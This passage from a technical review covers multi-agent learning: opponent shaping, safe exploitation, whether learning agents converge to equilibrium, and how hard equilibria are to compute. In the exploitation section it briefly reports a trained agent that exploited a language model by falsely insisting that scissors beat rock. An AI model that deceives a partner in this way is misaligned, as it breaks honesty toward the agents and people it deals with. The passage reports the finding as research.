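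They then used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that favours moves that help the partner when the agent has recently been doing well, and moves that hurt the partner when the agent has been doing badly. The trained agents averaged 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy agents, while unconditional cooperators got only 17.5 against greedy agents. The method is still unreliable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different model family failed. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, though the finished agent does not.

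### Exploiting a partner safely

Modelling a partner is risky if the partner can change. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' matching pennies experiment, the ordinary learner lost an average of 0.99 a round to the shaper, though choosing heads or tails with equal probability would have guaranteed it an average of 0. A language model that isn't learning can also be exploited. Piche and colleagues trained an agent against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, set to use little reasoning. The agent learned to take most of the value, sometimes by falsely insisting that scissors beat rock.

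In 2005, Powers and Shoham proposed a standard for learning agents. An agent should earn close to the maximum against a chosen class of opponents, do well against copies of itself, and earn at least close to the minimum it can guarantee itself against any other opponent. Powers and Shoham gave an algorithm that meets the standard when the chosen opponents never change their strategy, and they later extended it to opponents that react to recent moves.

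Playing a best response to a model of the opponent is risky when the model might be wrong. Against the earlier matching-pennies opponent who shows heads 80 percent of the time, always showing heads earns 0.6 a round, but it loses 1 a round if that pattern is a trap and the opponent switches to always showing tails. The agent comes out ahead on average only if it is more than 62.5 percent confident in its model. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), by Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling, accounts for this doubt with programs that assume the opponent follows the model with some fixed probability and otherwise plays to beat them. In poker, such programs could keep much of the gain from exploiting an opponent while becoming far less exploitable themselves.

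Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm set a stricter limit in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Their agent starts with equilibrium play and risks only what it has already gained on average from the opponent's mistakes, not counting lucky wins. It therefore never does worse overall than equilibrium play guarantees. In matching pennies, this rules out exploitation because playing heads and tails equally often earns the same on average against any opponent, so the agent never gains anything it can risk.

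These guarantees are much less useful outside zero-sum games. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, an agent can guarantee itself only 1, the payoff from mutual defection, and an extorter can leave it with only slightly more. Reciprocity offers better protection, though this protection hasn't been proven. When Piche and colleagues trained new agents against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, they could not exploit it and learned to cooperate.

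Training against exploiters also helps. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) discovered by trial and error a learning rule, DUOS, that uses only its own payoffs and the moves in its matches. They repeatedly trained opponents to beat the rule and then added those opponents to its training. In matching pennies, this cut its exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144, still above the zero achieved by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability.

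In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS plays very differently with different partners. By the end of its matches with naive learners, DUOS cooperated in 16 percent of rounds, while the learners cooperated in 93 percent. When it played copies of itself, both sides cooperated almost all the time. DUOS earned the highest average score in a tournament even though six of its eight opponents outscored it head to head, because an agent scores more by cooperating for 3 each than by winning 2.10 to 1.30.

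DUOS did worse in the game of chicken against two other shapers, one of them M-FOS, that had trained only against naive learners. Neither DUOS nor its opponents would yield, and most rounds ended in a crash.

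## Do learning agents settle into equilibrium?

Agents with low regret may never stop changing their strategies, and Bayesian agents come close to equilibrium only if their beliefs are compatible with how the others actually play. Neither result shows whether agents with more modest abilities ever settle on strategies that are best responses to one another.

### Circling the equilibrium

Suppose both players in matching pennies can see each other's current chance of showing heads and adjust their own gradually. After each round, each player checks how far the other's chance is above 50 percent. The first player, who wants to match, raises its own chance by half that amount, while the second, who wants to differ, lowers its own by half that amount. If the other's chance is below 50 percent, they move the opposite way. Each player moves in the direction that raises its payoff, which is how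 developers usually train neural networks.

| Round | First player's chance of heads | Second player's chance of heads | Distance from the even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 2 | 57.5% | 40% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 45.6% | 35% | 15.6 points |
| 6 | 31.7% | 43.1% | 19.5 points |
| 8 | 29.4% | 63.1% | 24.4 points |

The first player leans toward heads, so the second shifts toward tails. The first then shifts toward tails too, and the second moves back toward heads. Each adjustment is sensible, but the pair gets about 12 percent further from the equilibrium every round. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but don't reverse it. With infinitely small steps, the players would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, and their average play over each circuit would be exactly the even mix.

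In a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, even the average frequencies of play fail to settle. In one version, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The first earns a point by picking the same number as the second. The second earns a point by picking the number after the first's, with 1 coming after 3. In equilibrium, both pick each number a third of the time. Suppose both use fictitious play, start with 1, and keep their current number when another would do equally well. They play 1-1 once, 1-2 for 2 rounds, 2-2 for 4, 2-3 for 7, 3-3 for 12, 3-1 for 19 and then 1-1 again for 29. Each run is roughly 1.5 times as long as the one before, so the latest run always makes up about a third of the history and keeps shifting the frequencies.

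Together, the players earn more in this cycle than they would in equilibrium. In each round, one of them earns 1, whereas their combined equilibrium payoff would be only two-thirds.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reviews work showing that learning rules with good average guarantees may cycle, keep returning close to where they started, or behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference in the starting strategies leads to very different play. Numerical studies suggest that chaos is typical outside special classes of games. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 proof that low-regret learning can simulate any computation. No general method can predict where an arbitrary computation will end up, so an agent could know its partner's exact learning rule and still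 be unable to work out where their play will lead.

### Why no uncoupled rule works in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no learning rule of a very broad kind can avoid such failures in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. These rules adjust strategies smoothly and without randomness, and they are uncoupled, meaning that each agent uses everyone's current strategy and its own payoffs but not the other agents' payoffs. The theorem holds whether or not agents respond well to each other, or even try to, because the obstacle is their lack of information about each other's payoffs.

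The proof uses a game by the economist James Jordan in which three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who succeeds scores 1, and in the only equilibrium each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

Now suppose player 3 earns slightly more, 1.04, when it succeeds by showing heads. Player 3 is then willing to randomise only if player 1 shows heads about 51 percent of the time. So player 1's equilibrium strategy depends on player 3's payoffs, which player 1's rule cannot depend on.

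In the original game, player 1 might drift to 51 percent while the others are at 50. These strategies would be the equilibrium of the altered game, so any rule that works there must keep player 1 at 51 percent. But player 1's payoffs and everyone's strategies are the same in both games, so its rule must also keep it at 51 percent in the original game, where that is a mistake. The same reasoning applies to the other players, so no player corrects its own small errors.

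A similar argument shows that player 1 cannot respond to small errors by player 3 while player 2 is at 50 percent. Near the equilibrium, then, player 1 reacts only to player 2, player 2 only to player 3, and player 3 only to player 1. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the strengths of these reactions, small disturbances grow or shrink at rates λ that satisfy

λ³ = r₁r₂r₃.

Every nonzero number has three cube roots, counting complex ones, and at least one of them has a positive real part. Some small disturbance therefore grows and moves the players away from the equilibrium. If the product is zero, all the rates are zero, and there is no steady pull back toward equilibrium, which Hart and Mas-Colell require.

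Aumann and Brandenburger noted that rational agents are in Nash equilibrium if each knows its own payoffs and everyone's current strategy. This knowledge is not enough for learning agents to reach Nash equilibrium. However, uncoupled learning rules such as regret matching, in which an agent's adjustments don't depend on the other agents' payoffs, can reach correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, not entirely seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law": there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it.

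One way to weaken the theorem's assumptions is to give agents an internal memory, for example to forecast how their payoffs will change. Agents that do this can learn the equilibrium of Jordan's game. More generally, Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, proved that if an equilibrium is isolated, meets a mild regularity condition, and has every player using all its actions, some uncoupled rule with memory will converge to it from nearby starting points. But they also constructed pairs of games for which no rule can learn the equilibria of both. A developer would therefore have to know something about the game before choosing the rule, and an agent that meets strangers often won't know which game it is in.

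Some equilibria are also easier to learn than others. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) examines learning rules that move agents gradually toward a slightly randomised best response. If an equilibrium lies in a region that meets a condition called uniform stability, all such rules can approach it from nearby if the agents learn slowly enough, and getting closer requires slower learning.

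### Finding an equilibrium by luck

Agents can also reach equilibrium by sometimes acting at random. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) gave a simple rule that eventually leads agents to an equilibrium in any game that has one in which no agent randomises. Each agent remembers the last two rounds. If no agent changed its action between those rounds, and the agent's own action was a best response, it plays that action again. Otherwise, it picks an action at random.

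Two stag hunters using this rule choose at random until they happen to both choose stag twice in a row or both choose hare twice in a row. Each then sees that it is best-responding and never changes its choice. They take ten rounds on average to settle, and are as likely to settle on hare as on stag.

In some games, agents that remember only the last round cannot reach the equilibrium unless they start there. Each agent has to repeat its action whenever that action is a best response, because in some other game with the same payoffs for that agent, the current actions are the equilibrium. Agents that remember two rounds can use a repetition as a signal to check at the same time whether they want to stay with their current actions.

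Reaching equilibrium this way can take a long time. If only one of the M possible combinations of actions is an equilibrium, the agents have to happen to play it twice in a row, which takes about M² rounds. That is about 10,000 rounds for two agents with ten actions each, a million for ten agents with two actions each, and 10²⁰ for ten agents with ten actions each.

In games where agents must randomise, Hart and Mas-Colell's agents look for a longer repeating pattern in which the frequencies of each agent's actions are nearly a best response to the others'. If two players have two actions each, their chance of repeating a given 20-round pattern by luck is about one in a trillion. Once the agents find a suitable pattern, they repeat it forever. Their frequencies are then close to an equilibrium, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict every move. For the probabilities in each round to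 settle, the agents need a more flexible kind of memory that is not limited to a fixed number of recent moves.

Foster and Young, who had shown that strictly rational players can fail to predict each other, also developed a random-search procedure in which agents test a hypothesis about the others and replace it at random if it fails. The agents spend most of their time close to a Nash equilibrium but never stay there permanently.

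*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the 2003 theorem to identify which assumptions a designer has to give up. A designer can easily give an agent memory and randomness, so the theorem alone is a weak reason to expect real agents never to settle, and the search times are a better one.

### Games with a loop of equilibria

Milionis and colleagues proved a limit that holds even when agents know everyone's payoffs. In the following game, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1986, no rule that changes the players' strategies continuously, without randomness or memory, can make the set of Nash equilibria the place where all play ends up. The first player chooses a row and the second a column.

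| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

If both players choose A, they are in equilibrium. The second player can switch to C without gaining or losing anything, and A-C is also an equilibrium, as is every mixture in between. The first player can then switch to B without losing anything, which leads to B-C. Further switches of this kind take the players through B-B, C-B and C-A and back to A-A, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

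The set of all possible strategy pairs, by contrast, is a solid shape with no holes. A rule that drew every starting point into the loop would have to squeeze this solid into a ring without tearing it. That is impossible, for much the same reason that you can't pull a drum's skin onto its rim without tearing it. So either some starting points lead elsewhere, perhaps into a cycle, or the rule leads players away from some of the equilibria.

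The obstacle remains even if we accept approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than epsilon by switching strategies. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Milionis and colleagues found that it persists for epsilon up to about 0.09. For some smaller values of epsilon, it also survives small changes to the payoffs, so it isn't limited to a few exceptional games.

The result is weaker than it may sound because it depends on a demanding definition of convergence. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the exact version needs a degenerate game, in which numerical coincidences among the payoffs give players unusually many best responses. It also requires the players to approach a whole connected set of equilibria uniformly. If we require only that play always ends at some equilibrium, players can succeed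 in every game with the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium in advance and moving straight to it.

To use this rule, someone has to find the equilibrium first, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do this in every game. Biggar and colleagues show that following the rule is just as hard as finding an equilibrium. If agents could efficiently compute which way to move, the direction would give them a line that passes through an equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy. Biggar and colleagues also construct a second, more complicated family of rules that always converge, and show that these are hard to follow too.

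Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of every rule that always reaches equilibrium, meaning that if agents could compute each step efficiently, there would be an efficient way to compute Nash equilibria in every game. The conjecture is still open, and it is hard to prove because a rule whose steps are easy to compute might still take an exponential number of them to reach equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues did prove a partial version. If agents could also efficiently compute a score that improves at every step until they reach equilibrium, two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different would be the same.

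This moves the obstacle from the shape of the equilibrium set to the work each step requires. But in November 2026, Soleymani and colleagues showed that the shape still matters in another class of games that is important in practice. In these games, players choose numbers, such as the parameters of a neural network, and payoffs can curve in ways that make a best response hard to find. Researchers usually settle for a local equilibrium, in which no player can gain, to a first approximation, from a small change.

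One example is a zero-sum game in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoff involves nothing more complicated than squares and products of those numbers. The local equilibria form a six-sided loop and one separate point. No continuous, deterministic learning rule can both remain at every local equilibrium once there and move steadily toward the set of local equilibria from every starting point. The result covers gradient methods with momentum and other limited forms of memory, and it still holds if the game changes slightly.

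Soleymani and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover rules that use randomness, make sudden jumps, move along the loop, or head for one selected equilibrium. This theorem and the one by Milionis and colleagues rule out a guarantee that many researchers hoped to prove for standard training methods, but neither shows that a particular pair of agents will fail to settle.

### Where current play does converge

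Equilibrium is much easier for learners to reach in ordinary zero-sum games, where players have a fixed list of actions and payoffs are averages over those actions. Each player can infer the other's payoffs from their own, so Hart and Mas-Colell's argument does not apply. Some learning rules still fail, as the spiral in matching pennies shows, but a small change to the rule can fix this.

In this game, an optimistic player doubles the other's latest chance of heads, subtracts the previous one, and responds to the result. When both players do this, each stops overshooting because it responds to where the other is heading. If the players in the earlier example start again from 60 and 50 percent and use this rule, their distance from the even mix is 11.2 points after two rounds, 9.0 after four, 6.3 after six and 4.0 after eight.

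*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) lists this method and the extra-gradient method, in which players try out a step before deciding how to move, as two whose current play converges in zero-sum games. The current play of several versions of multiplicative weights, a popular low-regret rule, does not converge. This difference matters to developers because lists of probabilities are easy to average, but, as Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) note in *The Harder Path*, it isn't clear how to average strategies that neural networks represent.

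The optimistic players know each other's exact odds, but real agents often see only their own payoffs. Fiegel and colleagues proved that this makes reaching equilibrium much slower than learning a good average strategy. When an opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, all of an agent's useful actions earn the same, so the agent can't learn which to favour. As agents approach equilibrium, each therefore learns less per round about how to get closer. In matching pennies, heads earns 0.4 more than tails against an opponent who shows heads 60 percent of the time, but only 0.04 more at 51 percent. A difference a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many rounds to detect.

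*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best possible rates and adds a new one for players who can see each other's actions. In the table, the gap is the total that the two players could gain by changing their strategies, and t is the number of rounds. The last column ignores constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

| What each player sees | What converges | Gap after t rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
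|---|---|---|---|
| What every action would earn on average | Current play | 1/t | 100 |
| Own payoff only | Average play | 1/t^(1/2) | 10,000 |
| Own payoff only | Current play, on average over many runs | 1/t^(1/3) | 1 million |
| Own payoff only | Current play, with high probability | 1/t^(1/4) | 100 million |
| Own payoff and opponent's action | Current play, with high probability | 1/t^(1/2) | 10,000 |

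Seeing the opponent's actions helps so much because a player can then estimate the payoff of each combination of actions directly. Hait and colleagues point out that this information is often available. Companies can see competitors' prices, bidders in advertising auctions can see the winning bid, and defenders of a computer network may see which targets an attacker probed.

With d actions per player, Hait and colleagues' method needs about d⁴ times as many rounds as the table suggests. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, reduced this factor to d, which is the best possible apart from logarithms. For ten actions and a gap of 0.01, this cuts the number of rounds from 100 million to 100,000. In Zhang's method, each player runs a second learner in the background and plays a running average of that learner's strategies, whereas previously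 the average was only a summary that nobody played.

Some agents choose a value from a continuous range, such as a price or a share of a budget, rather than an option from a list. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for such agents that achieves the slower rate of 1/t^(1/4) without observing the opponent's actions.

All these guarantees assume that both players use the same method and that one wins what the other loses, so we can infer little from them about negotiations or about agents whose developers chose different methods.

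### How slow fictitious play can be

A proof that learning converges may put only a very weak limit on how long it takes, as with Robinson's 1951 proof for fictitious play in zero-sum games. If both players have ten actions, the proof allows the gap from equilibrium after t rounds to shrink as slowly as 1/t^(1/18), so cutting the gap to a tenth could take 10¹⁸ times as many rounds. In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is 1/t^(1/2), which would require only 100 times as many.

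Rock-paper-scissors behaves as Karlin expected. If both players start with rock, they play it once, then paper 3 times, scissors 5 times, rock 7 times, and so on. The gap is about 0.044 after 900 rounds and halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found the first counterexample in 2014, but it relied on an adversary to break ties between actions. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) showed that the conjecture also fails with a fixed tie-breaking rule, a case where many researchers had thought it might still hold. The paper's game has ten actions per player and no ties after the first round, and its gap shrinks at a rate of only 1/t^(1/3). The game joins three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play moves from one copy to the next, and play in each copy keeps cancelling progress made in the others.

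Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that there is no limit to how slowly the gap can shrink. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they built a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/t^(1/k), again with no ties after the first round. With k = 8, each player has 76 actions, and cutting the gap to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds. They developed the games and proofs with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the main construction with the proof-checking program Lean.

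Fictitious play is slow because it moves in discrete steps. Markakis and Santorinaios recount that in a continuous-time version, the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/t. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which games guarantee the rate that Karlin expected. A developer who uses fictitious play in an unfamiliar game therefore can't tell from the theory whether it will take a thousand rounds or too many to be practical.

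### Testing agents in use

The main impossibility theorems, by Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) and Milionis and colleagues, cover deterministic rules that respond only to current strategies. AI agents built on language models choose partly at random and can remember earlier rounds. The theorems therefore don't rule out that such agents settle into equilibrium, but whether they do has to be measured.

A steady average would be poor evidence that play has settled, because players who circle an equilibrium forever have one too. A better test would be to freeze the agents at regular intervals, train a replacement for each one to do as well as possible against the frozen copies of the others, and compare the replacement's earnings with the original agent's. If play is settling, the difference should shrink toward zero and stay there. Piche and colleagues did part of this when they trained new agents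 against a single finished one. Repeating it while all the agents continue to learn would take much more computation. The test should also include agents from different developers, because most of the positive results assume shared methods.

The test would also have to match the number of rounds agents really get. Two agents that update their strategies once an hour in a zero-sum contest get 8,760 rounds a year. Going by the table above, they could reach a gap of 0.01 in a little over a year if they see each other's actions. If they see only their own payoffs, reaching that gap with high probability takes more than 11,000 years, and the payoffs will have changed long before then.

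## How hard is it to compute an equilibrium or a best joint plan?

Agents that learn from each other can't reach a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game unless equilibria can be computed quickly, because anyone could compute them by simulating the agents. The computer scientist Kamal Jain made this point about markets, saying that if your laptop can't find the equilibrium prices, a market can't reach them either. The same limit applies to agents that use deduction, because an agent that expects its partner to play an equilibrium assumes that the partner can find one.

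Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a two-player game, the problem's size is the size of the payoff table.

### A path that must end

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, so the only difficulty is finding one. In a two-player game, once you know which actions each player sometimes uses, a computer can quickly work out the probability of each action. But a player with 20 actions has about a million possible sets of actions, so two such players have about a trillion pairs of sets to check.

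In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of problems, PPAD, that captures this kind of difficulty. Solving one is like looking for the end of a path through a vast building in which every room has at most one door in and one door out. You start in a room with a way out but no way in. Returning to a room you have visited would require an extra door in, so your path must end somewhere. To find your way, you have only two short programs that give the next room and the previous one. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) gives the formal version, called End-of-Line, in which any room at the end of a path counts as a solution, even if the path is not the one you started on. If room numbers have 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ rooms, and walking through all of them at a billion rooms a second would take about 40 trillion years.

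PPAD contains every problem that an efficient procedure can translate into this one. Finding a Nash equilibrium is in PPAD. For two players, an algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964 follows a path through pairs of strategies that fail the equilibrium test for at most one action, chosen at the start, until it reaches a pair that passes. The algorithm is often fast, but Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel built games in which the length of the path grows exponentially with the number of actions.

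Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed how to turn any End-of-Line problem into a game whose equilibria reveal a solution. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng extended this result to two-player games. Most researchers doubt that PPAD-complete problems have efficient algorithms, but nobody has proved that they don't. Cryptographers have shown that PPAD contains hard problems if "learning with errors", a problem behind some modern encryption, is hard enough.

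### How close an efficient algorithm can get

Agents could settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than epsilon by switching strategies. Researchers rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so with an epsilon of 0.5, a player might still gain half the range by switching.

A simple algorithm from 2006 achieves 0.5. It picks any action for the first player, finds the second player's best response to it, and then finds the first player's best response to that. The first player then plays each of its two actions half the time, and the second always plays its one. In matching pennies, suppose the algorithm starts with heads. The second player's best response is tails, and the first player's best response to tails is also tails. So the first player tosses a fair coin while the second always shows tails. The first player breaks even but could win every round by always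 showing tails. That gain is exactly half the range, so the result meets the guarantee even though it is far from an equilibrium.

Better algorithms lowered the guarantee to about 0.339 in 2008 and to one-third in 2023. Going further required a new construction, because researchers had shown that those algorithms perform that badly in some games. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered the guarantee to about 0.3095 in October. OpenAI's Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. The algorithm adjusts both strategies to shrink the larger of the two players' possible gains until small changes stop helping, then mixes the resulting strategies in a new way. Li and Li started work after corresponding with Davit Gondauri, whose preprint reported beating one-third by 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

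The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows how loose these guarantees are. Payoffs run from 0 to 6, and when both players cooperate, each could gain 2 by defecting, which is one-third of the range. Mutual cooperation therefore counted as an acceptable answer under the 2023 guarantee, and it narrowly fails under the new one.

Efficient algorithms do slightly better in symmetric games, such as those between two copies of a program in identical roles. Jaillet and Farina (2026), in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, achieve an approximation error of about 0.2929 and give both players the same strategy. Their algorithm repeatedly mixes in a little of another strategy that makes the most profitable deviations less attractive. It finds these corrections by solving zero-sum games, which can be done efficiently. But finding an exact symmetric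 equilibrium in these games is still PPAD-complete.

Guarantees are much weaker for larger groups. The classic guarantee for k players is an epsilon of 1 − 1/k, or 0.9 for ten players. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that, if a conjecture described below is true, finding an approximate equilibrium for any fixed epsilon below 1 takes more than polynomial time once there are enough players. This holds even if we accept answers in which, say, 99 percent of the players could gain more than epsilon by changing strategy.

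### Higher accuracy in more time

A 2003 algorithm by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta achieves any accuracy ε you choose in a two-player game, but it takes longer. If you drew about (log N)/ε² actions at random from each player's equilibrium strategy, where N is the number of actions, the sample would give every action nearly the same payoff as the real strategy does. So each player has some short list of actions that is good enough when played with equal probability, and the algorithm tries all lists of that length.

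This takes quasi-polynomial time, about N^((log N)/ε²). If the exponent were just log₂ N, a game with 16 actions would take about 65,000 steps and one with 256 actions about 2 × 10¹⁹. Halving ε multiplies the exponent by four.

*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) showed that for some fixed epsilon, no algorithm can do much better. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extended this to errors that shrink as the game grows. With earlier methods, researchers could only prove that the exponent in the running time had to be at least about (log N)/ε, which for an epsilon of 0.01 is a hundred times smaller than the algorithm's exponent. Golowich, who generated the results with GPT-5.6, closed this gap almost completely.

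Both bounds assume ETH-for-PPAD, the conjecture that End-of-Line takes time close to exponential in the length of the two programs. Golowich's bound also assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Under this conjecture, PPAD problems stay hard even if we accept answers that break a small fixed fraction of the constraints, and we can prove this without making the problems much longer.

OpenAI has since proved the second conjecture, in a preprint titled "The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: a quasilinear reduction". The theorem applies only to sufficiently small errors. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, studied the circuit problems behind many of these proofs. When every constraint must hold, the problems are PPAD-complete for any fixed error below one-sixth and easy for errors of one-sixth or more.

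### What the refutation of ETH changed

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the original Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), on which ETH-for-PPAD is modelled. According to ETH, solving a problem called 3-SAT takes time exponential in n, where the problem is to decide whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules that each mention at most three switches. The new algorithms take time 2 to the power of roughly n log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than exponential time.

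This affects equilibria because you can rewrite an End-of-Line problem as a 3-SAT problem of about the same length. But ETH-for-PPAD is stated only up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and the new algorithms reduce the exponent by no more than such factors. As Deng and colleagues point out, the refutations therefore don't directly contradict ETH-for-PPAD.

| Result | What it assumes | Status in December 2026 |
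|---|---|---|
| Finding an exact Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete | Nothing | Stands |
| Rubinstein: quasi-polynomial time is necessary for some fixed error | ETH-for-PPAD | Stands if the conjecture is true |
| Golowich: the 2003 algorithm is nearly optimal as the error shrinks | ETH-for-PPAD and PCP-for-PPAD | Now needs only ETH-for-PPAD |
| Deng and colleagues: any error below 1 is hard with enough players | ETH-for-PPAD | Stands if the conjecture is true |
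| Golowich: a similar bound for free games | ETH | Needs a new assumption |

In a free game, two teammates each answer a separate random question without talking, and a referee scores the pair of answers. Golowich's bound on how fast anyone can estimate the best achievable score relied on ETH itself. The bound can probably be rescued, because its proof uses ETH only to rule out algorithms that save a fixed power in the exponent, and the new algorithms save less. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many other bounds can be rescued this way, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether "weak ETH", which is equivalent to that hypothesis, is reasonable. After October, some caution about ETH-for-PPAD is also sensible.

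None of this makes equilibria easier to find in practice. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, traced the constants in OpenAI's proof. For problems with a limited number of rules per switch, the proof guarantees a gain over trying every setting only when the problem is too large for anyone to write down. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's method, but even with only one rule per switch, the improved version starts to beat the best older algorithms only at about 2⁴²⁰ rules.

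### Correlated equilibrium is easier, up to a point

If agents can follow a shared signal, the calculation can be much simpler. In Aumann's game of chicken, a player earns 6 if both yield, 2 for yielding alone, 7 for pushing alone and 0 if both push. Let a be the probability that the signal tells both players to yield, b that it tells only the first to yield, c that it tells only the second to yield, and d that it tells both to push. The first player obeys an instruction to yield if 6a + 2b is at least 7a, and an instruction to push if 7c is at least 6c + 2d. The second player's conditions are the same with b and c swapped.

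These conditions contain no products of unknown probabilities, so a computer can solve them efficiently by linear programming. It can also find the best solution, which here is a = 1/2 and b = c = 1/4. This gives each player an average payoff of 5.25, compared with 5 in Aumann's example. In a Nash equilibrium the players choose independently, so the probability of each outcome is a product of two unknowns, and linear programming no longer works.

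The list of probabilities grows quickly, though. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint outcomes. In 2008, Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden found an efficient method for many such games, but it requires each agent to have a manageable number of strategies, and agents often have too many. An agent that must set 50 yes-or-no options in advance has about 10¹⁵ strategies, even though 50 numbers are enough to describe the odds it sets for each option.

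*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, October 2026) proves that finding a correlated equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in polytope games, where linear constraints define each agent's options. The proof starts from a game in which two players each pick a point. The first wants to match the second's point, and the second wants to match the value of a function f at the first's point. In a Nash equilibrium, both pick the same point, which f leaves unchanged, and finding such a point is PPAD-complete. A correlated equilibrium can instead spread play over a set of points, as long as each is an average of values that f takes on points in the set.

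The spread can make the problem easy. Applying f a thousand times from any starting point produces a list of points that f maps to itself, apart from the two ends, so the list nearly meets the condition. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore prove hardness only when the answer must be short relative to its accuracy. In polytope games, their result covers extremely high accuracy and, now that PCP-for-PPAD is a theorem, errors that shrink as some power of the game's size. If the permitted error is fixed, low-regret methods are still efficient in many large games, including those with poker-like sequences of moves.

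Cheval, Horn and colleagues showed in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (November 2026) that finding an exact correlated equilibrium in such sequential games is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. In their version, a mediator gives each player a complete plan before play begins. If the mediator instead reveals its advice one move at a time, as von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed in 2008, an efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium. People designing protocols for agents can choose this second version because it is easier to compute.

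### The best equilibrium and the best joint plan

Agents usually care about which equilibrium they reach. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that deciding whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium with at least a given total payoff is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Cheval and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that the same question is EXPTIME-hard for correlated equilibria with complete plans in sequential games, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even if P equals NP.

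Teams make equilibria harder to compute even in zero-sum games, the best case in the earlier sections. With one player on each side, finding an equilibrium is easy. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that with two players on each side, the problem is PPAD-complete if teammates must choose independently, as bridge partners do. Finding the best equilibrium for a team is NP-hard even against a single opponent.

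Computing a best joint plan is hard even for a team with no opponent. Suppose two agents share a goal. At each step, each agent chooses between two actions and then privately sees one of two signals. Each agent's plan must give an action for every sequence of signals that agent might have seen.

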